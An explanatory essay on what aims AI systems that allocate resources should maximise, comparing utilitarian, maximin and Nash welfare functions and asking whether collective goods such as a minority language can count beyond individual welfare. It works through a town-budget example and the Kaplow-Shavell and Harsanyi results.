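# Collective goods and flourishing as aims for AI systems that allocate resources

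## What does it mean to give an AI allocator a collective good as its aim?

An AI allocator is an AI system that divides scarce things, such as money, services, tasks or attention, among people or purposes. Its designers give it an aim, usually a formula to maximise, and the usual formula is the total or average benefit to individuals. A collective good, such as a shared language or the life of a neighbourhood, is anything that people consider good for a group as a group. An allocator with a collective good as its aim would promote that good for its own sake, and would count more of it as an improvement even if the total benefit to individuals did not rise. Philosophers and economists were debating whether that makes sense long before people used software to allocate budgets.

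### Kinds of AI allocator

Public services use targeting algorithms to decide whom to help. As *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) describes, a model predicts from a person's records how badly they need help or how much they would gain from it, and the service then helps those with the highest scores first until the budget runs out. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of tutoring for students at risk of dropping out, public housing and early access to vaccines.

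Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, produces a different kind of allocator, a planner that learns which ways of sharing lead to good results. The planner in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) hands out money from a common pool to four players, who each choose how much to pay back before the next round. If they keep too much, the pool runs out of money. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies such a planner to simulated networks of overlapping local pools.

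Researchers have also asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to act as allocators. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 divide goods and money among a few imaginary people. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign tasks to a community of 12 recipients, each a smaller language model.

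Social media feeds allocate attention. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) reports that ranking posts by popularity concentrates exposure on a small set of creators, while collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, keeps nearly all creators in circulation. Feeds fit the usual picture of an allocator least well, because platforms mostly maximise engagement, which is not the same as benefiting anyone. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) attributes overconsumption to maximising engagement and proposes an auction in which users bid for one another's attention.

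### Social welfare functions

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks or scores outcomes for a whole society, usually from the welfare of its members. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938. Write uᵢ for the welfare of person i in a society of n people, and W for the score. Three functions come up again and again in work on AI allocators:

- the utilitarian sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
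- the maximin rule, W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), which scores a society by its worst-off member and which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls
- the Nash product, W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining

A small example from Hosseini and Khanna shows how these aims can conflict. Two people, here called Ana and Ben, must divide three goods. Ana values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

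| Division | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets goods 1 and 3, Ben gets good 2 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40 | 3,200 |
| Ana gets good 1, Ben gets goods 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 | 110 | 45 | 2,925 |
| Ana gets good 3, Ben gets good 1, nobody gets good 2 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 35 | 1,225 |

Giving Ana two goods is best by both the sum and the product. Giving Ben two is best by maximin, because the worse-off person then has 45 instead of 40. The sum and the product can also rank allocations differently. For example, payoffs of 100 and 10 have a larger sum than 50 and 50, but a smaller product (1,000 against 2,500).

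Targeting algorithms use the same method with predictions in place of known values. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues write the planner's problem as choosing π to maximise E[u(y, π(x))], subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α. Here x is what the records show about a person, y is that person's outcome, π(x) is the chance that the person receives the service, and α is the share of the population that the service has room for. E is the average over the population, so the objective is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of people. Even a programme for the worst-off fits this form. In their example, the system scores one point for each person it serves whose outcome is past a fixed cutoff, such as a jobseeker at high risk of long-term unemployment, and nothing otherwise, so concern for the worst-off amounts to counting the needy people reached.

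The sum, the minimum and the product depend only on individual welfare, so two outcomes that give each person the same welfare get the same score, whatever else differs between them. For example, if Ana's welfare is 80 and Ben's is 40 both while their town's local language is alive and after it has died out, all three functions score the two outcomes equally.

Welfarism implies that a tie is the right answer, because it holds that how good a state of affairs is depends only on how well off the individuals in it are. It leaves open what welfare consists of, which could be pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of things such as friendship and health. Some critics would rather count what people are really free to do. A welfarist can still care about the death of the language, since if it makes Ana lonelier, her number should have been lower than 80. But once the numbers for Ana and Ben are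 right, a welfarist thinks there is nothing else to count.

### Why the sum is the usual default

Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, looks at AI for allocating housing, donor organs and food, and finds that it usually has utilitarian objectives and otherwise has maximin or Nash objectives. He attributes this to the field's history of taking its measures from economics and computer science.

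A better reason than habit for using the sum is that it is impartial. A unit of welfare counts the same whoever receives it, and an official who has to justify a decision to the public will want to be able to say so. But impartiality can't fully explain the choice, because the minimum and the product also stay the same when Ana's and Ben's payoffs are swapped.

The sum stands out mostly because programmers can code it. If each person can receive one unit of the same service, the system can maximise the sum by predicting each person's gain and serving people in order, largest gain first. The Nash product shares much of this convenience, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Maximin does not, because the system has to keep checking who is now worst off. Ranking people this way assumes that one person's gain does not depend on who else is served. That assumption fails for a conversation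 class in a dying language, which is worth little to its only pupil. A utilitarian can account for this by predicting gains for whole groups of pupils, but then the simple ranked list no longer works, and the data public bodies hold about individuals may not be enough to predict those group gains.

This literature also uses the word "utilitarian" loosely. Shi and colleagues report that most of their 20 models have a strong utilitarian orientation by default. They measure efficiency as tasks completed per unit of cost, and a recipient's welfare as the number of tasks it has received. Giving a task to a strong recipient instead of a weak one raises output but not summed welfare, because the total number of tasks handed out stays the same. The finding is therefore about a preference for productivity over equal shares, which is different from maximising summed welfare.

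The default has some fierce opponents. In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that utilitarians at AI companies hope for a universe full of blissful AIs and might gamble with human extinction to bring it about. He had set out a philosophical case against impartial summing that June in *Eigenism* (2026). Impartial summing would favour the mayor of Chicago selling the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that turns electricity into bliss thousands of times more intense than anything a human can feel, if that bliss exceeded the joy the residents lost. Hendrycks regards the sale as a betrayal, because a mayor's job is to protect a particular community with its own laws, memory and trust.

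Hendrycks's replacement still has an agent or institution u maximise a sum, Σ cᵤ(i) · w(i), where w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i and cᵤ(i), a number between 0 and 1, is how closely i is connected to u. If every c is 1, this is utilitarianism. Each term contains somebody's wellbeing, so a community in which everyone's wellbeing is zero scores zero, however rich its shared traditions. But because connectedness is not itself welfare, two outcomes with the same wellbeing for everyone can score differently if people are more closely connected in one of them. Hendrycks therefore rejects impartiality outright and departs from strict welfarism, but he does not say that a community has a good beyond the lives of its members.

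Defenders of the impartial sum can reply that an unwelcome conclusion is weak evidence against a principle, since slave owners also disliked what impartiality implied. They can object that weights that rise with connectedness seem to favour people of one's own nation or kind. And a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. Other critics of the default start from different premises. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, for example, draws on African ethics to argue that AI should not maximise utility.

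### A town with a million euros

Imagine a town of 20,000 residents. Its council uses an AI system to divide 1 million euros a year among cash payments to residents, a hall where people teach and use a minority language with 800 speakers, and restoring the river. The council may split the money in any proportion. If all of it went to cash payments, each resident would get 50 euros. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a euro's worth of benefit adds the same amount to anyone's welfare.

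Restoring the river lowers the risk of flooding across the town. Economists would call this protection a public good, because the council cannot exclude some households from it and one household's safety does not reduce another's. (The pool in the four-player game is not a public good in this sense, because money that one player keeps is gone for the others.) If the work costs 300,000 euros, or 15 euros per resident, and is worth 20 euros to each resident, the benefits total 400,000 euros. An allocator that maximises the sum will then restore the river without needing any notion of a collective good. Residents have little reason to pay for a public good alone, but a shared budget solves this well-known problem.

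A council that cares how the system divides the cash, whether equally or with more for the poor, cares about fair distribution. The usual measures of fairness need only facts about individuals, even though fairness can look like a property of the group because it concerns how people's shares compare. In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen proposed scoring a society by its average income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person has everything). Shi and colleagues score their models in much the same way, with output per cost in place of average income. In the table above, Sen's formula uses only Ana's number and Ben's, and it gives the first two divisions the same score, exactly 50, because the second's greater equality offsets its lower average.

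Giving resources to groups instead of individuals does not change this either. *Who Pays the RENT?* notes that communities often skip individual targeting and divide resources according to the aggregated welfare of larger units, which is still a measure of the welfare of the people in them.

The hall is a harder case. Suppose it costs 200,000 euros, or 10 euros per resident. Each of the 800 speakers gains 200 euros' worth of company, lessons and pleasure from it, and nobody else gains anything. The benefits total 160,000 euros, which is 40,000 less than the cash would provide. A welfarist who likes the hall will say the forecast is too low because it left out the speakers' grandchildren, or the neighbours who enjoy living in a bilingual town. That may well be true, but it is an argument about the data. Someone who believes in a good of the group as such will say that the language's survival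 is good for the community that speaks it, and that this good still has to be counted after every effect on every individual has been included. On this view, the tie between Ana and Ben's two towns was a mistake. Some people would make a similar claim for the river itself and the life in it. The common good, meaning what members of a community owe it to one another to maintain, is a related idea, but it is as much about duties as about value.

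In practice it can be hard to tell which kind of claim people are making. Das mentions that transplant systems commonly put the sickest patients first, even though operating earlier on healthier ones might produce better results overall. One reason is that people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them, and this feeling is thought to damage cohesion. Cohesion here could mean many individuals' peace of mind, or a property of the society that a list of individuals' feelings would not capture.

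A council that wanted to build the stronger claim into its system could have it maximise u₁ + … + uₙ + λG, where G measures the state of the language and λ sets how much it counts. The system would then trade the language off against everything else at a fixed rate. With the numbers above, it would choose the hall if the hall's effect on λG was worth more than 40,000 euros. Alternatively, the council could keep the original sum and have the system maximise it on condition that G never falls below a set level. This would protect the language absolutely up to that level but give no weight to improvements beyond it.

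Both designs need a measure of G, and a bad one will do harm. If G is the number of people enrolled in classes, for example, the system can raise it by funding classes where nobody speaks the language. The council also has to know whether G is in the formula because the language matters in itself or because G stands in for benefits to individuals that the forecasts miss. The formula and the yearly budget could be identical either way, but only a council that added G as a stand-in should drop it once its forecasts of individual welfare are good enough.

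## Can a group have a good that is more than the sum of its members' goods?

A council that writes the state of its minority language into a formula has to decide what kind of good the language is. Someone who calls it good for the community as a whole could mean any of four things:

- joint provision: people have to act together to produce the good
- interdependence: what the good is worth to each person depends on who else takes part
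- shared practice: the good consists in what people do and understand together, so nobody can hand it out in portions
- group welfare: the group itself can do well or badly, apart from how its members are doing

The claims get stronger down the list, and a person can accept one without accepting the next.

### Joint provision and interdependence

No household can restore a river alone, so the town's residents have to act together to get flood protection. The council could still value that protection at 20 euros to each resident and add up the amounts. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, points out that whether people need to act together to get a good can depend on their circumstances. People in a polluted city have to organise to get clean air, while people in remote countryside already have it, and clean air is the same kind of good for both groups.

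Interdependence matters more, because it affects the size of the benefit. Suppose a language is worth n/10 to each of its n speakers. Ten speakers get 1 each, or 10 in total. If one of them stops speaking it, the other nine get 0.9 each, or 8.1 in total. The total falls by 1.9, because the leaver loses 1 and the other nine lose 0.1 each.

An official who counted only the leaver's loss would miss almost half the total loss. Adding up the losses from each speaker's departure would overstate what the language is worth, because ten departures at 1.9 each come to 19, nearly twice the true total of 10. That total is still the sum of ten people's welfare, although interdependence makes each person's benefit harder to predict.

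### Taylor's argument from shared meaning

The philosopher Charles Taylor tried to show that some goods resist this treatment altogether. His essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" is directed against welfarism, and in particular against the assumption that every good must in the end belong to some individual. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, a set of notes for students, goes through the essay. The argument runs roughly as follows:

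1. A sensation such as a toothache can occur whether or not anyone shares a language. Taylor calls this a plain event. A remark or a promise is a "meaning event", which can occur only against a background of shared language and custom.
2. Much of what people value depends on such a background. A joke, a hymn or an act of courage is good in its particular way because of what people in that culture understand by it.
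3. No individual owns the background. It exists in what people say and do with one another.
4. The culture is therefore not just a tool for producing these goods, because nothing else could produce the same ones. If the goods are worth having, the culture is worth fostering for itself.

Taylor denies that a language is a replaceable means to an end, as a restored river can be. A town can lower its flood risk by restoring the river or by building a wall, and a household that cares only about staying dry has no reason to prefer one over the other. But nothing can replace the minority language for someone who enjoys its puns.

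Taylor also discusses goods such as friendship, where the shared understanding is part of what people value. Two people who each secretly enjoy the other's company are not yet friends, because they lack that shared understanding. Hoipkemier (2018) credits Taylor with a strict sense of "common good" as something good "for us" rather than simply for me and for you.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a thing can have no substitute without being valuable for its own sake. Humans have no substitute for oxygen, but they value it only because it keeps them alive. Taylor's best answer is that oxygen causes the good things in life, while a language is part of them, as words are part of a pun. But a part of something good need not be good in itself.

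It also matters what kind of fact about the group the argument uses. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, illustrates this with baseball. Nobody can steal a base alone in a field, so knowing whether Pat is playing baseball requires knowing about her team, though not whether the team is doing well. If playing baseball is good for Pat, a fact about a group helps explain her welfare, but the welfare is still hers.

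### Participatory goods

Legal philosophers developed a similar idea while arguing about rights. According to *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, Denise Réaume coined the term "participatory goods" for goods that people can enjoy only by taking part with others. *Rights and Participatory Goods* (Morauta, 2005) sets out the standard definition, on which the good is itself an activity that needs more than one person, rather than a separate result of that activity. Friendship and speaking one's native language are the usual examples, though Morauta says only that some part of their value is participatory. Someone who reads alone in the language still gets something from it.

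Joseph Raz's theory of rights, which framed the debate, holds that a person has a right when one of their interests is important enough to put other people under a duty. Jeremy Waldron argued that no individual could have a right to a communal good such as a culture, because it has value for the members together, not for each of them separately. Réaume argued that if one speaker had a right to the living language, others would have a duty to speak it with her, which her interest alone could hardly justify. Raz made a similar argument about public goods, but concluded only that individual rights to them were unlikely.

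Marmor gives the individualist reply that something can be good for a person even if that person can't enjoy it alone. One of Waldron's examples was the conviviality of a party, and Marmor answers that the party is convivial but the guests benefit. In the same way, democracy is good for the members of a society, and there is no separate entity called society that also benefits.

The reply works against Waldron, but it leaves open what the guests' benefit consists of. Imagine that two friends who live far apart each spend their evenings writing to an AI that imitates the other perfectly, and neither finds out. Their evenings feel the same as if they were writing to each other, but they are no longer in touch. If welfare is pleasure, a welfarist has to say that they have lost nothing. A welfarist who finds that absurd can count friendship among the things that make a life go well, so that both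 friends' welfare falls. The group's good is then still the sum of its members' goods, but each person's welfare depends partly on a relationship, so an official can't measure it by examining people one at a time.

In *The Theoretical Framework*, Nebel (2022) describes a case in which shared meaning seems to matter beyond anyone's share of the benefits. The people of a village build a school, with help even from some who cannot read. A shopkeeper rents an empty classroom for storage and gradually takes over the building, until the teacher has to hold lessons in the playground. Nebel thinks the villagers are angry mainly because the shopkeeper has violated what the school means to them, and only secondarily because they have lost what was due to them. But the children are also worse off, so the case does not isolate the loss of shared meaning. Even if the children learned just as much outdoors,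 an individualist could count the villagers' disappointment as a loss to each of them.

A cleaner test would also remove the disappointment. Suppose that over sixty years the town's 800 speakers and their descendants gradually switch to the majority language. Nobody forces them, nobody regrets it, and the children's lives go as well as they would have otherwise. On Marmor's view, nothing bad has happened. Deneulin and Townsend (2007), in *Public Goods, Global Public Goods and the Common Good*, would presumably disagree, since they hold that living well is found in the lives of communities as well as individuals.

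Taylor's argument supports them less here than one might expect. It starts from people who value what the language makes possible and concludes that they must also value the language, but no such people remain at the end of the sixty years. Calling the loss bad therefore requires the further premise that a language has value whether or not anyone still cares about it. A council that acted on this premise might also spend money in ways that left every resident slightly worse off, and this possibility is the basis of the main formal objection to collective aims.

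In the rights debate, Marmor worries that a right to a shared culture would put other people under a duty to value it, which a liberal society should rarely impose. Morauta suspects that the interest in speaking one's native language is too weak to oblige others to join in, though he thinks stronger interests in other participatory goods might be enough. He also discusses the argument that friendship has to be voluntary and that nobody can have a duty to do something voluntarily. The practical lesson for a council is that an allocator can still pay for a hall and a teacher, but it has to rely on the speakers to talk to each other.

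### What members of a community owe one another

Another tradition objects to welfare totals because it treats the common good as part of a relationship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good*, the members of a university should protect academic freedom on campus because they owe it to one another to care for their shared interest in teaching and inquiry. People outside the university are not in that relationship.

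Welfare totals are agent-neutral, meaning that everyone has the same goal. Even prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the welfare of the worse-off, is agent-neutral. In the encyclopedia's example, a prioritarian parent might have to harm her own child if this slightly benefited worse-off strangers. Most people think it would be wrong for her to do this because she is the child's parent.

Suppose a neighbouring town also has a dying language, with 2,000 speakers, and a hall there would cost the same 200,000 euros and give each speaker the same 200 euros' worth of benefit. If the council used a neutral sum, it would fund the neighbours' hall, which would do 400,000 euros' worth of good. Adding a term for the survival of languages would not keep the money at home, since the neighbours' language counts as well. Aiming at the common good would keep it there, because the council has obligations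 to its own residents. Hendrycks's weights, which rise with connectedness, are one way to build this partiality into a sum. A utilitarian can also reply, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, that the world goes best overall when citizens look after their own community, so pursuing the common good is a useful policy for increasing the total rather than a rival aim.

Duke (2016), in *The Distinctive Common Good*, defends a stronger idea, that the common good is a good of the community as such. This is the traditional "distinctive" conception in natural law theory, which derives the authority of law from basic human goods. John Finnis favours an instrumental conception, on which the common good is the set of conditions that help members pursue their own goals. Mark Murphy favours an aggregative one, on which it is the individual goods of all the members taken together, and he thinks the distinctive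 conception adds nothing to the reasons those goods already provide. Duke responds with an account based on Aristotle, in which members take part directly in the good of their political community, and argues that it helps to explain why law has authority over them.

Duke illustrates the point with a case from Michael Pakaluk. Some homesteaders band together against an outside threat, and one of them has to leave his own farm to hold a position that matters more to the defence of all the farms. Duke says that giving up this kind of sacrifice would mean giving up the traditional common good altogether. But maximizing the sum of the members' goods can require the same sacrifice. If leaving raises the risk to his own farm by 50 percentage points and lowers the risk to each of nine others by 10, the group can expect to lose 0.4 fewer farms than if he stayed. The example shows that both the common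 good and a total can conflict with one member's interests, so Duke's case against Murphy has to rest on the account of participation and authority.

Those who accept a common good also disagree about how members should reason. On a communal conception, citizens set aside their private and sectional interests and ask what serves them as citizens. In a debate about trade rules, they would ignore the effect on their own industry and consider national security or the productivity of the whole economy. The encyclopedia compares them to a family who try to save their burning house without arguing about whose bedroom comes first. On a distributive conception, citizens begin with the competing claims of different groups and settle them by a principle, such as John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they do the most for the least advantaged group. The encyclopedia notes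 that Rawls leaned towards the communal side and used the difference principle mainly where common interests could not settle a question.

The communal conception may be worse for the language hall than a distributive one. The 800 speakers are 4 percent of the town, so on the communal view their wish for a hall looks like a sectional interest that citizens should set aside. A distributive conception at least gives them a claim. Defenders of the communal view can say, as the encyclopedia does about support for the arts, that a facility may belong to the common good without being in every member's individual interest, if it helps people understand one another.

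Brian Barry's work suggests a better argument for the hall. Thakkar (2022), in *Working for the Common Good*, observes that very few facilities leave everyone better off after paying for them, and that a national opera certainly does not. Barry's solution was to ask which general policies people have an interest in as members of the public. Everyone may gain from a policy of building roads wherever the need meets some standard, even if no single road would be worth its cost to everyone. Likewise, residents who will never enter the language hall might have reason, as citizens, to support a policy of funding meeting places for any group that needs one.

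### Can a group itself do well or badly?

A common good belongs to people in their role as members, whereas the claim about group welfare makes the group itself a beneficiary. *Group rights and shared interests* reaches a version of this claim by arguing that individual interests alone cannot justify genuine group rights, so anyone who wants such rights must ascribe an irreducible interest to the group as a whole. One could equally well conclude from the same premise that groups have no such rights.

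Wiland distinguishes four views of group welfare. Eliminativists think that groups have no welfare, which is plausible for a crowd waiting outside a shop. On reductive views, a group's welfare depends only on the welfare of its members. On independent views, it depends on something else, such as how many widgets a firm makes. On partial views, it depends on both the members' welfare and another factor, such as success in the group's mission. A group can have a good beyond what its members' welfare determines only on the independent and partial views.

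Wiland argues against reductive views with an example from Ben Bradley. One population has 100 moderately happy people. Another has 99 unhappy people and George, who is so well off that the second population has the higher average. For example, if the first 100 people are each at 50, and the second population has 99 people at 10 and George at 5,000, the averages are 50 and 59.9. It seems wrong to say that the second group is doing better. But this is a problem for averages, and a rule that gave less weight to very high levels of welfare could avoid it while still relying only on the members' individual welfare.

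*Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (Takahashi, 2026) gives a stronger case. A company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Every employee and shareholder is better off, but the company has lost assets, which seems bad for it. If it is, a group does not always do better when all its members do. The philosopher Wayne Sumner would answer that talk of a group's welfare is either a metaphor or a way of referring to its members. "Bad for the company" might then be shorthand for bad for its future staff and owners.

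Many philosophers also think that only conscious beings can have welfare, which would exclude companies. Takahashi replies that on most theories welfare depends on things like satisfied desires or achievements, and that organised groups have aims they can achieve. He proposes the weaker requirement that a thing can have welfare only if it is conscious or has a part that has welfare. This excludes chairs but allows companies. As Takahashi recognises, it might also allow far too much if any collection of people counts as a whole with parts.

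Even if Takahashi is right, his argument doesn't apply to the language. He limits it to organised groups that have some way of making decisions, and the language's 800 speakers have none. An association that ran the hall would qualify, but it could grow rich by renting the hall out for weddings while the number of speakers fell. Wiland doubts that organisation is what matters and suggests that a group's welfare may depend on its aims, though the speakers may not share an aim either. Group welfare is easiest to believe in for firms and states, which makes it an awkward basis for defending the language.

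Wiland suggests that members can benefit from their group's welfare. He imagines two college runners on opposing teams who finish a race with identical times. Each is sixth on her team, and only a team's five fastest runners count toward its score. One runs for Arkansas, which wins. The other runs for the losing team but grew up supporting Arkansas and is just as pleased by the win. Wiland finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner still benefits in a way the other does not, though he allows that readers may disagree. If he is right, the team's success makes her own life better, so a measure of her welfare should include it.

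Benefits could then pass back and forth between a group and its members. In Wiland's illustration, a discovery raises a scholar's welfare from 50 to 60, which raises her department's from 500 to 510, which adds about 0.1 to hers, and so on. The gains shrink quickly, leaving her below 61 and the department below 511, which answers the worry that her welfare would grow without limit. But anyone who added the department's welfare to hers would count the discovery roughly twice.

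### What the allocator would have to represent

If the hall is a collective good only in that it must be provided jointly, the town's system needs the hall's cost and a forecast of each resident's benefit. When the system adds up the benefits, cash comes out 40,000 euros ahead of the hall.

Interdependence can reverse this result without any appeal to a collective good. Suppose each speaker gains 200 euros because there are 800 people to talk to, so that with n speakers the hall is worth n/4 euros to each. If the hall attracted 95 newcomers, the 895 speakers would gain about 224 euros each. Their total gain would be just over the 200,000 euros that the hall costs, so the sum would favour it. A system that predicted a fixed 200 euros per speaker would get a total of 179,000 euros and reject it. The system needs an estimate of how each person's benefit changes as others join, which is much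 easier to add than a new theory of value.

A table with one row per resident does not hold enough information to assess a shared practice. The system would also need to know who speaks the language with whom, whether parents pass it on, and what the speakers think the hall is for. Otherwise, it might treat a profitable storehouse as a success. Gore (1997), in *Irreducibly social goods and the informational basis of Amartya Sen's capability approach*, finds a similar limitation even in Sen's approach, which considers what people are really free to do but still judges outcomes only by properties of individuals. An individualist could use this data to correct the numbers for individual speakers, while a follower of Taylor would give the practice its own weight.

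To serve the common good, an allocator would also need to take into account which council it works for and what that council's residents owe one another. Otherwise, it might send the money to the neighbouring town. Whether the residents must care about these things themselves is a separate dispute.

If groups have welfare of their own, the language community would be the 20,001st beneficiary. For the community to get the hall, its own gain would have to exceed the 40,000-euro gap, which equals the hall's benefit to 200 of its speakers. That gain would have to exclude anything the system had already counted as a benefit to individual speakers. The football club and the local bank could then claim to be beneficiaries too. On Takahashi's argument, the bank has a better claim than the language community because it is organised, has aims and can fail to achieve them.

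## Would a collective aim require making everyone worse off?

Suppose an allocator in Ana and Ben's town scores outcomes as u₁ + u₂ + g, where u₁ and u₂ are Ana's and Ben's welfare and g measures the state of the local language. In outcome x, Ana and Ben each have a welfare of 10 and the language has died out, so g is 0 and the score is 20. In outcome y, they each have a welfare of 9 and the language is healthy enough that g is 3, so the score is 21. The allocator picks y, although both people would be better off in x.

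This choice violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the first is better. This is a weak requirement because it applies only when everyone gains, so it doesn't determine how to weigh Ana's gain against Ben's loss. But *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) proves that a rule will violate the principle in some cases if it gives weight to anything besides individual welfare and is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in what people have never cause a sudden jump in the score it gives.

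### The proof

The proof has four steps:

1. If a rule gives weight to something besides welfare, there are two outcomes in which each person has the same welfare but which the rule scores differently. Call the higher-scoring one A and the other B.
2. Take something that everyone wants more of, such as money, and add a little for each person in B. Everyone is now better off in the improved B than in A.
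3. If the rule is continuous, a small enough addition raises B's score by less than the gap between A and B.
4. The rule therefore still prefers A, although everyone is better off in the improved B.

Outcomes x and y fit this recipe. In y, Ana and Ben both have 9 and g is 3, for a score of 21. If g were 0 instead, the score would be 18. Raising both people's welfare by 1 from there gives x, which scores 20, still less than y. Giving the language less weight does not solve the problem. If g counted for a hundredth as much, the gap would be 0.03, and the rule would still rank y above an outcome with g at 0 and an extra 0.01 for each person.

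*Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) also gives a simpler argument, without assuming continuity. If everyone is in the same position, a policy that lowers total welfare lowers each person's welfare by the same amount, so choosing it on the basis of some other principle makes everyone worse off.

Compared with equal cash payments, the language hall makes the 800 speakers better off and the other 19,200 residents worse off, so the Pareto principle does not rank the two. This comparison does not settle whether the hall avoids the problem, because the council could also spend the same 200,000 euros on unequal payments.

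| Use of 200,000 euros | Gain to each speaker | Gain to each other resident | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cash | 10 | 10 | 200,000 |
| Language hall | 200 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Unequal cash | 201 | about 2 | 200,000 |

If the formula values the hall's effect on the language at 50,000 euros, the hall scores 210,000 and wins. Yet the council could make every resident better off than the hall would by giving them different amounts of cash instead. The same is true of any project whose benefits to individuals add up to less than its cost, as long as the council can pay different people different amounts.

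Because the language term is worth 50,000 euros, the system will never give up more than 50,000 euros in total benefits, or 2.50 euros per resident, for the sake of the language. A council might find that loss acceptable, but Kaplow and Shavell object to any loss that leaves no individual better off.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a related result in 1955, for choices that involve risk. His aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

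- each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities
- the allocator ranks prospects by the expected value of its own score
- if every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the allocator

It follows that the score must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant. By the third assumption, the score depends only on those utilities. The first two require a coin toss between two outcomes to score exactly halfway between the outcomes' own scores, and only a linear formula always does that. The theorem does not establish that the weights are equal, which takes a separate argument about impartiality.

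Kaplow and Shavell's result allows a council to use any continuous formula that depends only on welfare and rises when everyone gains, including maximin and the Nash product, but Harsanyi's theorem excludes both of these. Suppose a coin toss will give Ana 10 and Ben 2, or the reverse. The product is 20 either way. A guaranteed 5 for each has a product of 25, so an allocator that maximises the expected product prefers it, although both people expect 6 from the toss. A council that uses the product for the sake of equality therefore already accepts some choices that everyone expects to be worse for them.

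Defenders of the product can answer that the toss is sure to leave one person far behind. They could also multiply the expected utilities, which gives the toss a score of 36, but then the toss scores higher than either of its results and the second assumption fails. Amartya Sen questioned whether utilities inferred from how people rank gambles measure those people's welfare; if they don't, the theorem's weighted sum is not the sum of welfare that utilitarians want to maximize.

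### Giving up continuity

Kaplow and Shavell's proof uses continuity only to derive a stronger principle, Pareto indifference, from the Pareto principle. Pareto indifference holds that two outcomes are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. For any consistent ranking within a single society, it is equivalent to welfarism. Anyone who thinks the death of the language matters even when Ana and Ben's welfare is unchanged has already rejected Pareto indifference. Without continuity, they can still accept the Pareto principle.

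Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, shows how a collective aim can avoid making everyone worse off. He starts with a ranking that gives weight to fairness and may violate the Pareto principle. Everyone has a right to the option this ranking puts first, but they can waive that right together if they all prefer something else. The ranking then chooses among the options they all prefer, and the process repeats until there is no other option they all prefer.

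In one of Chang's examples, the council must divide a fixed amount of wealth between two people, one of whom enjoys seeing the other do badly. A rule that added up every satisfied desire would give the malicious person more than half. Chang's ranking ignores malice and divides the wealth equally, and the victim can insist on doing at least as well as under that division. So fairness affects who gets what, even though Chang's rule never picks an option that is worse for everyone.

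Kaplow and Shavell reply that this gives fairness almost no weight. If an unfair policy saves everyone a billionth of a cent compared with a fair one, Chang's rule ranks it higher, however unfair it is. Chang (2000) answers in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that this happens only when everyone gains and would agree to the change. If even one person would lose, fairness can override any amount of welfare.

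Chang also points out that continuity would exclude some purely welfarist rules. Leximin, for example, ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off. It puts (5, 9) above (5, 8), but adding 0.001 to both people's welfare in the second outcome moves it ahead. Chang is right that a rule with strict priorities can be reasonable and still jump like this. But whenever everyone stands to gain, the jump in his rule always goes against fairness, or in the town's case against the language.

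### Giving up independence

Chang's rule also violates independence, the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Chang illustrates this with Sen's story about a prude, a lewd man and a scandalous book. The prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude had to. Sen used the story to argue that individual liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle. If each man decides for himself, the lewd man reads the book, though both would have preferred the prude to read it. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

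Chang keeps the principle and lets the two men trade their rights. Suppose the book exists only in a language the lewd man cannot read. The best outcome is that nobody reads it, since the prude does not want to. Then the lewd man finds a dictionary. He now has a right to read the book, but both men would prefer the prude to read it instead, so the best outcome is now that the prude reads it. Finding the dictionary reverses the ranking of "nobody reads it" and "the prude reads it", even though the lewd man never reads the book.

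Kaplow and Shavell call this absurd. They argue that an option nobody is going to choose can't change which of two other options is morally better. Officials would also have to find out which unchosen options were possible, and people might spend money to make an option possible just to influence the result. Chang replies that the lewd man's right to read the book gives him real bargaining power, but only if he can read it.

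The same thing would happen in the town. Suppose the council values the language at 50,000 euros and breaks ties in favour of equal payments. If there is no suitable building for a hall, Chang's rule selects equal cash. If one comes up for sale, the hall becomes the council's first choice, but everyone prefers unequal cash to the hall, so the rule selects unequal cash. Each speaker then gets 191 euros more because of a building that the council never buys. One could defend this as compensation for giving up a claim to the hall, but in an automated system it would reward anyone who could get a project added to the options just to be paid for dropping it.

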